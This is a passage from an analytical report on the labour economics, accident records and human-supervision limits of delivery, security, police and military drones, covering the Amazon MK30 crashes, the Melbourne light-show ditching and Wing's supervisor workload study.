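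The saving therefore depends on having one person watch several sites. Sunflower Labs, the security company with a waiver for one pilot to fly up to six drones, could in principle have one person watch six sites, at about $44,000 a year per site. Adding a drone at the price police pay would bring the total to between $104,000 and $154,000 per site, or roughly half the cost of the guard. A drone can replace a guard's rounds more easily than the rest of the job, because it can't open a gate or detain anyone, so the site still needs somebody to send.

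Docks also do part of the rooftop pilot's job more slowly. Police in Redmond, Washington, told CJTTEC that their docks cannot swap a drone's battery as quickly as a person can, and that this delays responses. If a drone flies for 40 minutes and then charges for 80, continuous coverage takes three drones, so a company that saves the pilot's wage has to buy two more aircraft.

Inspecting a pipeline or power line is a better fit for automation, since the images don't usually need immediate review. One analyst can review images from several flights the next morning without holding up the drones. The large labour saving comes from flying beyond visual line of sight. CJTTEC says that keeping the drone in view typically limits it to 1 to 1.5 miles from the launch site. A crew inspecting 30 miles of power line would have to set up 10 to 15 times, whereas a helicopter could fly along the whole line.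 CSIS makes a similar point about disaster surveys, which used to require ground crews or expensive crewed aircraft.

Replacing a helicopter with a drone saves money even if the drone has its own pilot. Suppose the helicopter costs $1,000 an hour, including $60 in wages for a crew of two. Switching to a drone with one dedicated pilot saves nearly all of the $1,000 and adds $30 in wages, plus the cost of the drone. The pressure to share or remove that pilot comes later, when companies are competing with other drone companies and wages are the largest remaining cost.

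Small inspection firms may see little of this saving. Commercial UAV News estimates that complying with the proposed Part 108 could cost a firm tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, which for many small firms could exceed the extra income from longer flights.

Some drone inspections don't require anyone to watch the video. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) describes a prototype that lets a person instruct drones in ordinary language. One example instruction is to estimate the volume of a power plant's biomass pile every weekday at 2 pm. The plant's staff need only the estimate, though a person still approves the flight plan. The researchers want one person to manage several drones and several types of mission this way, but they do not report how much staff time the prototype saves.

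### Military and border aircraft

Large military drones need far more people. The US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper can stay in the air for most of a day. A pilot flies it, a sensor operator points the camera, and analysts, often at another base, study the video. Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The pilot's and sensor operator's seats therefore require more than eight people, not counting analysts or cover for leave and training.

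The US Air Force has had trouble finding enough drone operators. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014) that the service had fewer crews per patrol than it considered best and had set no minimum. Air Force guidance warned that too few crews would harm flight safety. In the 2013 fiscal year, the service recruited 110 new drone pilots, short of its goal of 179. A second GAO review in 2020 found that it still had too few pilots and sensor operators. Such shortages are a reason to automate even when wages are a small part of an aircraft's cost.

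The Air Force tried having one pilot control several aircraft long before delivery companies did. In the 2000s it bought control stations from which one pilot could fly up to four Predators, an earlier surveillance drone. Each Predator still had its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five people instead of eight. This is the 38% saving in the table, which excludes the analysts, whose work did not shrink.

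US Customs and Border Protection, which flew a version of the Reaper on the border, put the drone's cost at $2,468 per flight hour. In December 2014 the inspector general of the agency's parent department put it at $12,255, after including pilots, equipment and overheads that the agency had left out. Because the difference combines all three, it doesn't show what the pilots alone cost. But a comparison must include pilots to show whether a drone is cheaper than a crewed aircraft or a ground patrol.

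### What automatic detection saves

Software can reduce viewing time by searching the video for people, vehicles, hot spots or damage. It scores each possible detection and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. The viewer then checks the alerts instead of watching all the video. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 partly because its drones were collecting more video than its analysts could study.

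How much time this saves depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose checking an alert takes two minutes and each feed produces three alerts an hour. One viewer could then cover at most ten feeds. At 15 alerts an hour, the same viewer could cover only two. Rain, animals or a badly chosen threshold could cause enough false alarms to eliminate most of the saving.

Real events are also rare at most sites. Ten feeds with three alerts an hour each produce about 22,000 alerts a month. If two of those are real intruders, a viewer will dismiss roughly 11,000 false alarms for each real one. Merritt and colleagues list false alarms among the routine disruptions at the sites they study. They also warn that strong alerts can narrow a viewer's attention to the highlighted spot, so that the viewer loses track of everything else.

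Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the software then misses more. If it detects 95% of intruders, one in 20 gets past, and nobody is watching the feed to notice. A person who watches an empty car park all night will also miss some, so software doesn't have to be perfect to do better. How serious a miss is depends on the job. A burglar who gets past a security drone is unlikely to come back. An inspection drone that overlooks a small leak may find it on the next flight, although the same software may well miss it again in the same light.

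In police work, mistaking a harmless object for a gun or missing a real one can get someone shot. Hickman and Jenkins watched a recording of a Chula Vista call about a man playing with a gun outside a fast-food restaurant. The drone's video showed that it was a cigarette lighter shaped like a gun, so the officers could approach calmly. Software that labelled it a gun might have had the opposite effect, and software that overlooked a real gun would have sent officers in unprepared. A police force that removes the person watching the video to save money loses some of the judgement it bought the drone for. People can't always tell either. In another Chula Vista case, the drone followed a woman who appeared to be firing a gun near the ocean, and police learned that it was an airsoft gun, which shoots plastic pellets, only after they had stopped her car.

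### When watching people becomes cheap

The cost of labour has been a protection for people who might be watched. Being watched is a separate harm from unsafe flying, since a drone can film someone's garden every day without coming near another aircraft. DroneXL points out that the FAA's waivers cover only whether the flights are safe for the airspace.

The argument became stronger in 2012, when the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones*, a case in which police had used a GPS tracker to follow a suspect's car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks without a tracker would have taken a large team, so police would have done it only in unusually important cases.

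Bankston and Soltani calculated that five agents secretly following a suspect in five cars cost about $275 an hour. A radio beeper on the suspect's car cut the team to two agents, at $105 to $113 an hour. A GPS tracker needed agents only to install and remove it, and cost 36 cents an hour over 28 days. The FBI had 3,000 trackers in use at the time of the ruling. Following that many people by car would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the FBI employed.

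Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb that a new surveillance method violates people's reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, should then impose legal limits to replace the practical limit of cost. Under this rule, the beeper was acceptable but the GPS tracker was not. They admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary, and they leave drones to later work.

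At Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour per person, and excluding equipment as they did, a drone with its own pilot and viewer costs $100 an hour, 2.75 times cheaper than the five cars. If one pilot flies four drones but each keeps its own viewer, the cost per drone falls to $62.50, or 4.4 times cheaper. If one viewer also handles all four feeds, it falls to $25, or 11 times cheaper. Under the rule, police could use a fully staffed drone as an ordinary improvement, but would break the rule if they removed enough of the staff. The comparison is rough, since a small drone would need others to relieve it as its battery ran down. Bankston and Soltani also left out the cost of reviewing what the police collect. This omission matters little when police are tracking a dot on a map, but viewing can be the largest labour cost of drone video.

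Some evidence suggests that drones are already widely used for minor matters. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, cites an analysis of Chula Vista's records in which many flights were for loud music, mental health concerns and homeless people. The city, however, told Hickman and Jenkins in 2021 that it sent first-responder drones only to its two highest categories of call, and a spokesman told the San Diego Union-Tribune much the same in 2026. If many of the flights for minor matters took place while the city was paying a pilot on every launch roof, labour cost was already doing little to limit drone use. The Appeal's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* warns of drones that can follow one vehicle across a whole city and film through apartment windows. EFF adds that the company Flock Safety has given its drones the ability to read number plates, which does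 not require a person to watch the video.

One reply is that the law should limit surveillance directly. A law can allow police to look for a lost child and restrict them from filming a noisy party, whereas high wages make both equally expensive, and a rich police force can afford both. Slobogin (2012), in *Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society*, proposed setting such limits by statute, building on the idea that many harmless observations of a person can add up to a search. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that the Supreme Court's rulings on digital tracking already make it a search when police use AI to analyse video in their real-time crime centres. Bankston and Soltani also want legal limits, and use cost to decide when they are due. They do not suggest that police should stay inefficient.

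The reply seems right about the best limit, but the law is still patchy. According to CJTTEC, at least 18 states require police to get a warrant before using drones for surveillance or to gather evidence, usually with exceptions for emergencies. Few states say how long police may keep the video, so departments mostly decide for themselves. Unless the video is evidence, New York's police keep it for 30 days, Chula Vista's for 90 and Brookhaven's for about 180. These periods matter more as software improves, because a department that could never have paid people to watch months of old video could search it automatically.

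Legal limits also need someone to enforce them, whereas the cost of wages restrains a police force without outside help. EFF wants residents to have a say before their police buy drones and wants departments to publish their flights. Chula Vista does publish its flights, but a newspaper publisher who asked for some of the video had to litigate for about four years before a court ordered the city to hand it over.

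## Does a human supervisor prevent accidents?

To prevent an accident, a remote supervisor has to notice the danger, decide what to do and send a command, and the drone then needs time to respond. Suppose noticing and deciding take five seconds each and sending takes two. That is quick for someone who is also watching other drones, but a Wing drone cruising at 59 miles an hour travels about a fifth of a mile in those 12 seconds.

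Whether 12 seconds is fast enough depends on the hazard. A storm ten miles away, moving at 30 miles an hour, takes 20 minutes to arrive, which gives a supervisor time to pause launches while the drones already in the air finish their trips. But a drone that loses all power at 200 feet hits the ground in about three and a half seconds. The table assumes a supervisor with a map, weather reports and alerts but no live video.

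| Hazard | What the supervisor can see | Time available | Can the supervisor help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm or rising wind | Forecasts and wind readings | Minutes to hours | Yes, by pausing launches |
| Closed airspace | A notice or a phone call | Usually minutes | Yes |
| Crewed aircraft | A symbol on the map, if the aircraft broadcasts its position or a sensor finds it | Often under a minute | Sometimes |
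| Another drone | Both positions on the map | Seconds | Rarely |
| Crane, cable or building | Nothing, unless someone has reported it | Seconds | Rarely for the first drone, often for the next |
| Lost radio link | An alert | None, as commands no longer arrive | Only by holding other drones back |
| Faulty sensor | Often the same false reading | Seconds to minutes | Only if other information contradicts the sensor |
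| Falling on people | At most, an alarm | Under four seconds from 200 feet | No |

Timing matters most when a drone might hit a crewed aircraft, because the collision could kill everyone on board. A helicopter at 140 miles an hour and a drone at 60, flying straight at each other, close a two-mile gap in 36 seconds. If the supervisor takes 12 seconds to order a landing and the drone descends from 300 feet at ten feet a second, it reaches the ground after 42 seconds, which is too late. A warning at three miles would leave 54 seconds, which is enough. But the software that puts the helicopter on the map receives the same warning, and could start the descent without the 12-second delay.

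A supervisor is more useful when the warning comes from outside the system. For example, a fire chief might phone to say that a helicopter is heading to a burning warehouse, and the supervisor could pause launches before the helicopter appears on any screen.

Visual observers don't depend on an aircraft's radio signal, but people are not very good at spotting aircraft. Nelson (2025), in *R22 pilots did not see each other before fatal mid-air crash*, reports on two helicopter pilots who collided just after taking off from an Australian cattle station. Neither had noticed the other. When an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) partly blamed an "overreliance" on pilots looking out for other aircraft, according to KEYT. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision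 Over Potomac River in Washington* calls for better collision-avoidance technology, among other reforms. The comparison with drones is imperfect because an observer standing in a quiet field, unlike a pilot in a cockpit, may hear a helicopter long before seeing it.

### What a rescuer is worth

A simple formula separates what the automation does from what the supervisor adds. Let H be the number of hazards that drones meet in a million flights, A the chance that the automation fails to handle one, and F the chance that the supervisor then fails to rescue the drone:

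accidents per million flights = H × A × F

Suppose drones meet 1,000 hazards in a million flights and the automation fails to handle 1% of them. Without a supervisor, there are ten accidents. A supervisor who rescues half of the drones in trouble prevents five accidents, while one who rescues 2% prevents one accident in every five million flights.

People also cause accidents, for example by launching into bad weather or sending the wrong command. If E is the number they cause in a million flights, the formula becomes:

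accidents per million flights = H × A × F + E

| Chance of rescue | Accidents if people cause none | Accidents if people cause one |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 |

In this example, the supervisor has to rescue more than 10% of the drones in trouble to reduce the total number of accidents. This gets harder as the automation improves. If engineers make it ten times more reliable, only one accident per million flights remains to be prevented, and a supervisor who prevents it but causes another leaves the total unchanged.

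A company can lower E by giving supervisors fewer ways to do harm. Wing's supervisors have no flight controls to mishandle, but the landings they can order carry their own risks. In 2022 a Wing drone in Queensland made a precautionary landing and came to rest on a power line. The Robot Report says it caught fire after 11,000 volts passed through it, and about 2,000 homes lost power for 45 minutes. If a supervisor orders drones down whenever a helicopter might come close, most of the landings will be unnecessary, and a few may end like this one. (Wing no longer flies in Australia. It stopped in January 2026 after seven years, according to Nelson (2026), in *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations*.)

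The chance of rescue also varies by hazard. Suppose two of the ten accidents would come from slow hazards, which the supervisor catches 80% of the time, and eight from fast ones, caught 2% of the time. The supervisor then prevents 1.76 accidents per million flights, 1.6 of them from slow hazards. A company could therefore keep about 90% of the benefit by paying someone to watch only the weather and the airspace. These conditions are much the same for every drone in an area, so the work of monitoring them grows more slowly with fleet size than the work of watching each flight.

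The formula overstates the benefit of a supervisor because it treats the supervisor's failures as independent of the automation's, when the supervisor and the automation often rely on the same sensors. If an altitude sensor wrongly indicates that a drone has landed, the supervisor's screen will probably show the same error.

### Crashes too fast to stop

A false altitude reading brought down two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones on 16 December 2024, at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the first drone dropped its package, flew back to its landing pad and cut power to all six propellers while still 217 feet up. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet. Each fell to the ground in less than four seconds, and a drone falling from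 217 feet can land at up to 80 miles an hour.

RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* quotes the NTSB's stated cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Bloomberg reported that the update had made the drones' lidar, which measures height with laser pulses, more prone to errors in rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Whether or not rain was involved, a supervisor could have done nothing for the first drone. A supervisor who had worked out the cause within four minutes might have delayed the second drone's landing, but the drone would still have had to land with the same software.

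Mechanical switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon's previous model had two on its underside that closed when it touched the ground, and it registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. The company called it irresponsible to assume that they would have prevented the crashes, and said it had since combined several sensors so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident.

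Another drone crashed at Pendleton in February 2025 while an experienced pilot was supervising only that drone. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the pilot had 215 hours on the MK30. Amazon was testing how the drone would land in an emergency, and had put a cart in the delivery area as an obstacle. Another employee flew a small drone over the MK30, which descended to avoid it and struck the cart. The MK30 came to rest, then rose again without being told to, began to swing about and crashed.

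Amazon designed this test to be difficult, so the crash doesn't indicate how often drones crash on real deliveries. It does show that assigning one pilot to each drone doesn't guarantee that the pilot will prevent a crash. The NTSB attributed the crash to the aircraft's failure to keep clear of the obstacle, though it also listed the pilot's control of the aircraft among its findings.

Being close enough to hear the drone may not help either. DroneDJ (2022) reports that a delivery drone in Scotland made an unusually low sound while hovering, then dipped and spiralled down a few seconds later. The pilot tried to regain control and fly it back to the launch site but failed, and a remote supervisor would not have heard the sound.

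### The crane in Arizona

In Amazon's most serious accident on a delivery route, a drone hit a crane that had gone up after staff checked the area for obstacles. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records, gives a timeline of the accident, which happened on 1 October 2025 in Tolleson, near Phoenix. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops every morning and again around midday. That morning they scanned at 6:58 and saw no obstacles. Between 7:30 and 8:00, a construction crew raised a crane to about 197 feet, close to the drones' planned altitude of about 200 feet. At 9:49 an MK30 drone flew into the crane's boom, its battery came out, and a fire started.

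A supervisor with a map could not have known about the crane. Live video might not have been enough either. According to FLYING, the MK30's top cruising speed is 73 miles an hour. At that speed, a supervisor who first noticed the boom when the drone was 500 feet away would have had less than five seconds to react.

More staff would have helped if they had been outdoors scanning for obstacles instead of supervising from a desk. The crane had been up for almost two hours, so a scan at nine o'clock would probably have found it. Suppose Amazon scanned 12 times a day instead of twice, and each scan took one person half an hour. At $30 an hour, the ten extra scans would cost $150 a day. That is 15 cents per flight at a site with 1,000 flights a day, or 75 cents at a site with 200. The higher figure is more than the 64 cents per delivery for a supervisor with 20 busy drones. Amazon did add work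 for people after the accident. Its own review found no fault in the system, but it introduced extra visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*.

The second collision is the strongest argument in these investigations for having a supervisor. The first drone's data stopped at 9:49:03. According to NTSB Reports, another MK30 left the same depot more than seven minutes later, at 9:56:25. It took much the same route and hit the same crane, and Amazon lost contact with it at 9:58:08. The crane's operator had stopped work and was still inspecting the damage from the first drone.

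Seven minutes is ample time to notice that a drone has disappeared and pause launches, even for someone watching many flights. The NTSB's factual report on the collision describes the ground crews' scans but not what Amazon's supervisor saw or did, so it does not establish whether nobody noticed, somebody noticed but had no authority to stop the flights, or the company's procedures allowed them to continue. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem".

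Software could also have stopped the second drone, with a rule that halts launches whenever a drone disappears in flight. But somebody would then have to find out why the drone had disappeared and decide when to resume launches. That work takes minutes or hours and may involve phoning a building site, so it suits a person much better than a last-second rescue does.

The crane is an example of a common-cause event, in which one cause affects many drones. The formula above counts each drone separately, so it leaves out the benefit of stopping the rest of the fleet. If the crane had stayed up and Amazon had sent a drone past it every nine minutes until the midday scan, about 13 more would have flown towards it. A supervisor who could not save the first one or two drones could still have prevented most of the damage.

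### Cables in the garden

Other Amazon drones have hit obstacles. In November 2025 an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden, then landed automatically. AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026) reports a February 2026 crash in Richardson, near Dallas, in which falling debris did little damage and started no fire. On 20 November 2026 a drone struck a fibre-optic cable in a Detroit suburb after making a delivery. *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) cites the customer's account that the cable knocked off a propeller. The drone, which weighs about 83 pounds, tried to keep climbing, then crashed onto a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines, but nobody was hurt.

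The MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, so in Waco and near Detroit the drone had probably passed the cable safely on its way down. When it climbed back into the cable, a supervisor would have had a second or two to react, and a thin cable is hard to see on video. Someone inspecting the garden beforehand could have taken as long as they needed to find it. The Detroit customer said his home was put on a list of places where drones don't deliver after the crash, which would have been prevented if the home had been listed a day earlier.

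In these cases, the number of drones per supervisor probably made little difference. The outcome depended on how carefully somebody had checked the route and the delivery point before the flight. Cutting back on these surveys could make collisions with cables much more likely, while assigning more drones to each supervisor may add little to that risk.

### Five hundred drones in the wind

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated a July 2023 light show over Melbourne's harbour in which one person supervised 500 drones and 427 of them ended up in the water. Light-show drones are more fragile than delivery drones, fly about 1.5 metres apart and have no sensors to avoid one another. But the supervisor's job was similar to supervising delivery drones, since software flew every drone while the supervisor watched a screen and could intervene.

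The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) describes a flight with a crew of seven: a supervisor (legally the pilot in command), a copilot and five support crew, one of whom arrived late. The drones could fly in winds of up to 8 metres a second. About 20 seconds after the launch command, the supervisor's screen showed a wind speed of 9.9 metres a second. The drones hovered over the launch site for roughly another 35 seconds, but no alarm sounded, and neither pilot knew that the screen displayed the wind speed, which a software update had added.

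The drones then moved out over the water, where the wind rose to 18.5 metres a second. Dozens had been showing errors for about a minute when the supervisor first ordered the swarm to hold its position. That command failed because the supervisor had not selected any drones. A second attempt five seconds later worked, but by then the motors were too weak to hold the drones against the wind. Within about a minute, the control station lost contact with almost 400 of them.

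The 12 seconds assumed earlier would have been enough to keep the swarm from leaving the launch site. The supervisor told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed the reading. The copilot was also present but was assigned to watch the swarm and the sky, and so wasn't checking the screen. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an alarm for excessive wind.

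The crew intervened successfully once, when a drone flew away from the others and the supervisor told the copilot to shut off its motors. The support crew and patrol boats had kept people away from the water beneath the show, which probably protects them from falling drones better than anything a supervisor can do once the drones are falling.

People also caused this accident in the first place. The last wind reading on the ground was 14 knots, against a limit of 15.6, and the supervisor knew that the wind was likely to be stronger higher up. The supervisor didn't know that the company's wind plan included the option to send up a single drone to test conditions. For 18 of the last 30 minutes, the supervisor was busy reprogramming the show to avoid a boat's mast. The port had allowed only a 15-minute slot, the client was waiting for a decision, and the company's new chief executive had come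 to watch. The copilot, who outranked the supervisor as the company's chief pilot, said several times that conditions were suitable.

A client can't pressure software, so a program that ended the flight above 8 metres a second would probably have prevented the loss. But somebody has to set such a limit, and a company under the same pressure may override it. Delivery companies face a milder version of this pressure whenever bad weather delays orders while they are paying staff.

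In response, the company now requires two approved pilots at every show, test flights to measure the wind, fixed points at which the crew must decide whether to continue, and fewer interruptions before launch. Adding a second person reduces the first person's workload only if the second knows the job. The 2023 crew already had two pilots, but the copilot had done only one show in the previous six months and was not approved to command one, so the supervisor had taken over some of the copilot's tasks.

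In May 2026 another light show, over Sydney Harbour, lost 89 drones. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* described drones crashing within metres of people. The ATSB is still investigating, so it is too early to say whether the crew caused the accident or could have stopped it.

Human error can bring down a large surveillance drone too. In April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection lost a Predator B, its version of the Reaper, near Nogales, Arizona. One of the two consoles in the control station froze, and the pilot switched control to the other. The lever that had been adjusting the camera at the second console now controlled the engine's fuel, and its position cut the fuel off. The pilot had not followed the checklist, which required matching the levers before switching. The NTSB also found that an instructor was absent who should have been in the control station, so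 a second person might well have prevented this crash. A delivery supervisor could not make the same mistake, having no fuel lever, but also could not restart an engine.

### What the accident files leave out

Accident investigations make supervisors look worse than they are. Every accident with a supervisor on duty is one the supervisor failed to prevent. If supervisors rescued 90% of the drones in trouble, investigators would see only the other 10%. When a supervisor pauses launches before a storm, there is no accident to investigate and usually no public report.

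Companies could fill this gap with their own records. Each time a supervisor pauses launches or orders a landing, the company could simulate what the drones would have done without the command. The simulations would show how many accidents the supervisor prevented and how many interventions were unnecessary. Adams and colleagues found that Wing's supervisors very rarely order drones to land, which could mean that the drones seldom need to land or that supervisors seldom recognise the need in time.

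Official records also omit many minor accidents. The NTSB classed the cable strike in Waco as a "non-action event" and declined to investigate it, although it was much like the later, more serious strike near Detroit. Near misses are more common than collisions and could reveal trends sooner. Australian Aviation cites ATSB figures of 194 near encounters between drones and crewed aircraft in 2019, about double the number three years earlier. But these counts don't show how often a person on the ground had already moved the drone out of the way.

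Calculating an accident rate requires the number of flights as well as the number of crashes. Amazon told Gil that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day and have delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026. Gil lists two crashes that year, in Richardson and near Detroit. If Amazon made 500,000 flights, that is one publicised crash per 250,000 flights. With only two crashes, the rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 70,000 and one in two million, not counting any unreported crashes.

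Measuring the effect of a staffing change would take far more flights. Suppose a company has one crash in every 250,000 flights, and it doubles the number of drones per supervisor. If the crash rate doubled, the company would need about six million flights before the change and six million after it to have a good chance of detecting the increase. At 6,000 flights a day, each period would last a little under three years. If the crash rate rose by only 10%, the company would need about 400 million flights in each period, which would take roughly 180 years at the same pace.

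## How many drones can one person supervise?

Crash records would take years to show whether giving each supervisor more drones is dangerous. Researchers have therefore mostly calculated how much of a person's time each robot takes or watched people supervise a fleet. Their estimates of how many robots one person can supervise range from fewer than two to more than a hundred, mostly because the studies differ in what the person has to do for each robot.

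### The fan-out formula

The oldest method comes from ground robots. In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah began using the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can control at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long it can work while its user ignores it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user must then spend on it. The usual formula is:

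drones per person = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a supervisor can ignore a drone for ten minutes and then has to spend 30 seconds on it. During those ten minutes the supervisor has time for 20 other drones, which makes 21 in all. A driver can ignore a car for almost no time, so the formula gives one car per driver.

The formula tends to overestimate how many drones one person can supervise. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by placing simulated robots at random and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. People who used the robots stepped in much sooner. They saw dead ends coming, or didn't trust the robot to get round an obstacle, and gave it short, safe errands instead. A drone that can fly alone for ten minutes will not save its supervisor any time if the supervisor keeps checking it.

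Interaction time also grows with the size of the fleet. Olsen and Wood divide it into checking which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command, which is a minor part of the total. Checking and remembering take longer when there are more robots, so the time per robot measured with a fleet of three will underestimate the time needed with a fleet of 30. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) add in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that a person's free time depends on the design of the interface as well as on the robot's autonomy.

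Measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, was low. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's users gained little from having more than about eight simulated robots. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) measured a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan for themselves and 1.66 for robots that could not. These robots needed frequent instructions, whereas a delivery drone normally needs none between take-off and landing.

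Later researchers corrected the formula for the time a robot spends waiting for attention (WT):

drones per person = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 30 seconds on average, the number one person can supervise in the example falls from 21 to 11. But the wait rises faster than the number of drones. If drones need attention at random moments, and some interactions take longer than others, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 19 seconds with ten drones, 42 seconds with 15 and 95 seconds with 21. A 95-second wait hardly matters for a search robot that has run out of instructions, which is the kind of delay fan-out was designed to measure, but it is far too long for a drone on a collision course with a helicopter.

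### Fifty drones, one at a time or all at once

Delivery drones need so little help that the formula gives very large numbers. If each drone needs two minutes of a supervisor's attention every 20 flight hours, the uncorrected formula allows about 600 drones per person. At that rate, a supervisor with 50 drones, the number Wing once had permission for in Australia, would deal with two or three problems an hour and spend 8% of the time on them. Two problems would overlap about once every five hours, and the second drone would usually wait no more than a minute or two.

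This calculation assumes that the drones have problems independently. A storm, a radio failure or a sudden airspace closure can affect all 50 at once, and a supervisor who needs two minutes to make a decision about each drone would take 100 minutes to get through them all.

| Drones per supervisor | Share of time spent on independent problems | Time to deal with every drone in turn |
|---|---|---|
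| 1 | 0.2% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 0.8% | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 3% | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 8% | 100 minutes |

If flights last ten minutes, all 50 drones will have come down somewhere before the supervisor gets to the sixth. Even ten supervisors with five drones each would need ten minutes, at ten times the wages. A single command to the whole fleet takes two minutes, however many drones each person supervises.

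Wing's pause on launches is such a command, and it works because the drones already in the air can fly safely without the operator's help. A single command may do harm when different drones need different responses. In a sudden wind, for example, a drone close to home should return, while one with a low battery on the far side of the city might be safer landing nearby.

Surveillance produces more decisions of this kind. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) worked with firefighters on drones that search rivers for drowning people. Several drones may report a victim at the same moment, and a person may have to judge whether they have all detected the same one, whether it is a person, and which drone should stay. The operator may also need to stop a drone with a low battery from flying home if no other drone can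 see the victim. The operator can't settle these questions with one command to the whole fleet, and all of them can come up within the same minute.

The number of drones one person can supervise depends less on the average workload than on how many separate decisions that person could have to make in the worst few minutes. The average is much easier to measure, and most of the experiments have measured it.

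### Six supervisors in Dallas

The most relevant experiment is the one Adams and colleagues ran with Wing. Seven of the company's supervisors took part at a Wing training site, but the researchers discarded one's results because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six were men aged 28 to 45 who had done the job for one month to four and a half years. Each supervised two 60-minute simulations on the same day, covering a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth.

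In the first session, an average of 27 to 31 drones were in the air. Three supervisors had drones flying from 10 nests, and the other three had drones flying from 24. In the second session all six had 24 nests and an average of 76 drones, with a peak of 96. (The average was about 90 in the first week of the experiment and 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find out why.)

Each hour consisted of six ten-minute blocks in a fixed order. One crewed aircraft appeared near the drones in the second block, and two appeared in the fourth. In the sixth, the weather became bad enough that the supervisor should have paused launches. The other three blocks were routine. The researchers designed the aircraft encounters so that none required a pause.

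The supervisors wore sensors that recorded their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and forearm muscle activity. An algorithm turned these recordings into a workload score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counts as overload, and a score below 20 counts as underload, meaning too little to do.

The researchers compared these scores with the predictions of a standard planning tool, which they ran with the average numbers of drones from the trials. The tool normally adds the same workload for every extra drone, so going from 30 drones to 76 would multiply the work of monitoring them by two and a half. The researchers thought this unrealistic, because a person scanning a screen does not study each symbol separately. They used a logarithm instead:

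w = a × (1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload of monitoring n drones, a is the workload for one drone, and r sets how fast the workload grows as n increases. With their value of r, 0.5, going from 30 drones to 76 increases the workload by only about 17%.

Even this milder model predicted average workload scores of 78 in the first session and 92 in the second, both far into overload. The measured averages were 28.5 and 29.4 for the two groups in the first session and 29.2 in the second, and no one's score ever reached overload. The predictions were about three times too high, and anyone who used them to set staffing would have concluded that even 30 drones were too many. The researchers attribute the error to the limits of the tool and the lack of good workload models for this kind of work.

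The eye-tracking data may explain why the extra drones made so little difference. In the second session, the supervisors spent 60% of their recorded viewing time on the map of crewed aircraft and only 18% on Wing's own screen, which shows the drones. Most of their clicks on the map were to look up details of a crewed aircraft. Flying more drones doesn't change the number of crewed aircraft over Dallas, so it doesn't add to most of the supervisors' work.

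The number of launch sites may matter more. In the first session, the three supervisors with 24 launch sites clicked on their screens and consulted their instructions about 90% more often than the three with 10, though both groups had roughly 30 drones in the air. However, the groups were made up of different people, and the number of these actions in a session ranged from 83 to 548, so one or two unusually active supervisors could explain the gap.

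The researchers thought the size of the service area, the density of drones and the variety of the terrain were more likely to affect performance, and planned to test these in a second phase. They do not appear to have published results from that phase as of early December 2026.

### Who noticed the wind?

Adams and colleagues also asked 18 questions in each session to test whether the supervisors understood what was happening. The supervisors answered 93% correctly in the first session and 96% in the second, but the answers were easy to guess. One question asked which aircraft was behaving most erratically, and any aircraft on the map counted as a right answer when no encounter was under way. The others asked whether the supervisor expected to change the system's status soon, and the right answer was nearly always no. Someone who named a random aircraft and otherwise said no would have scored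 at least 14 out of 18, or 78%.

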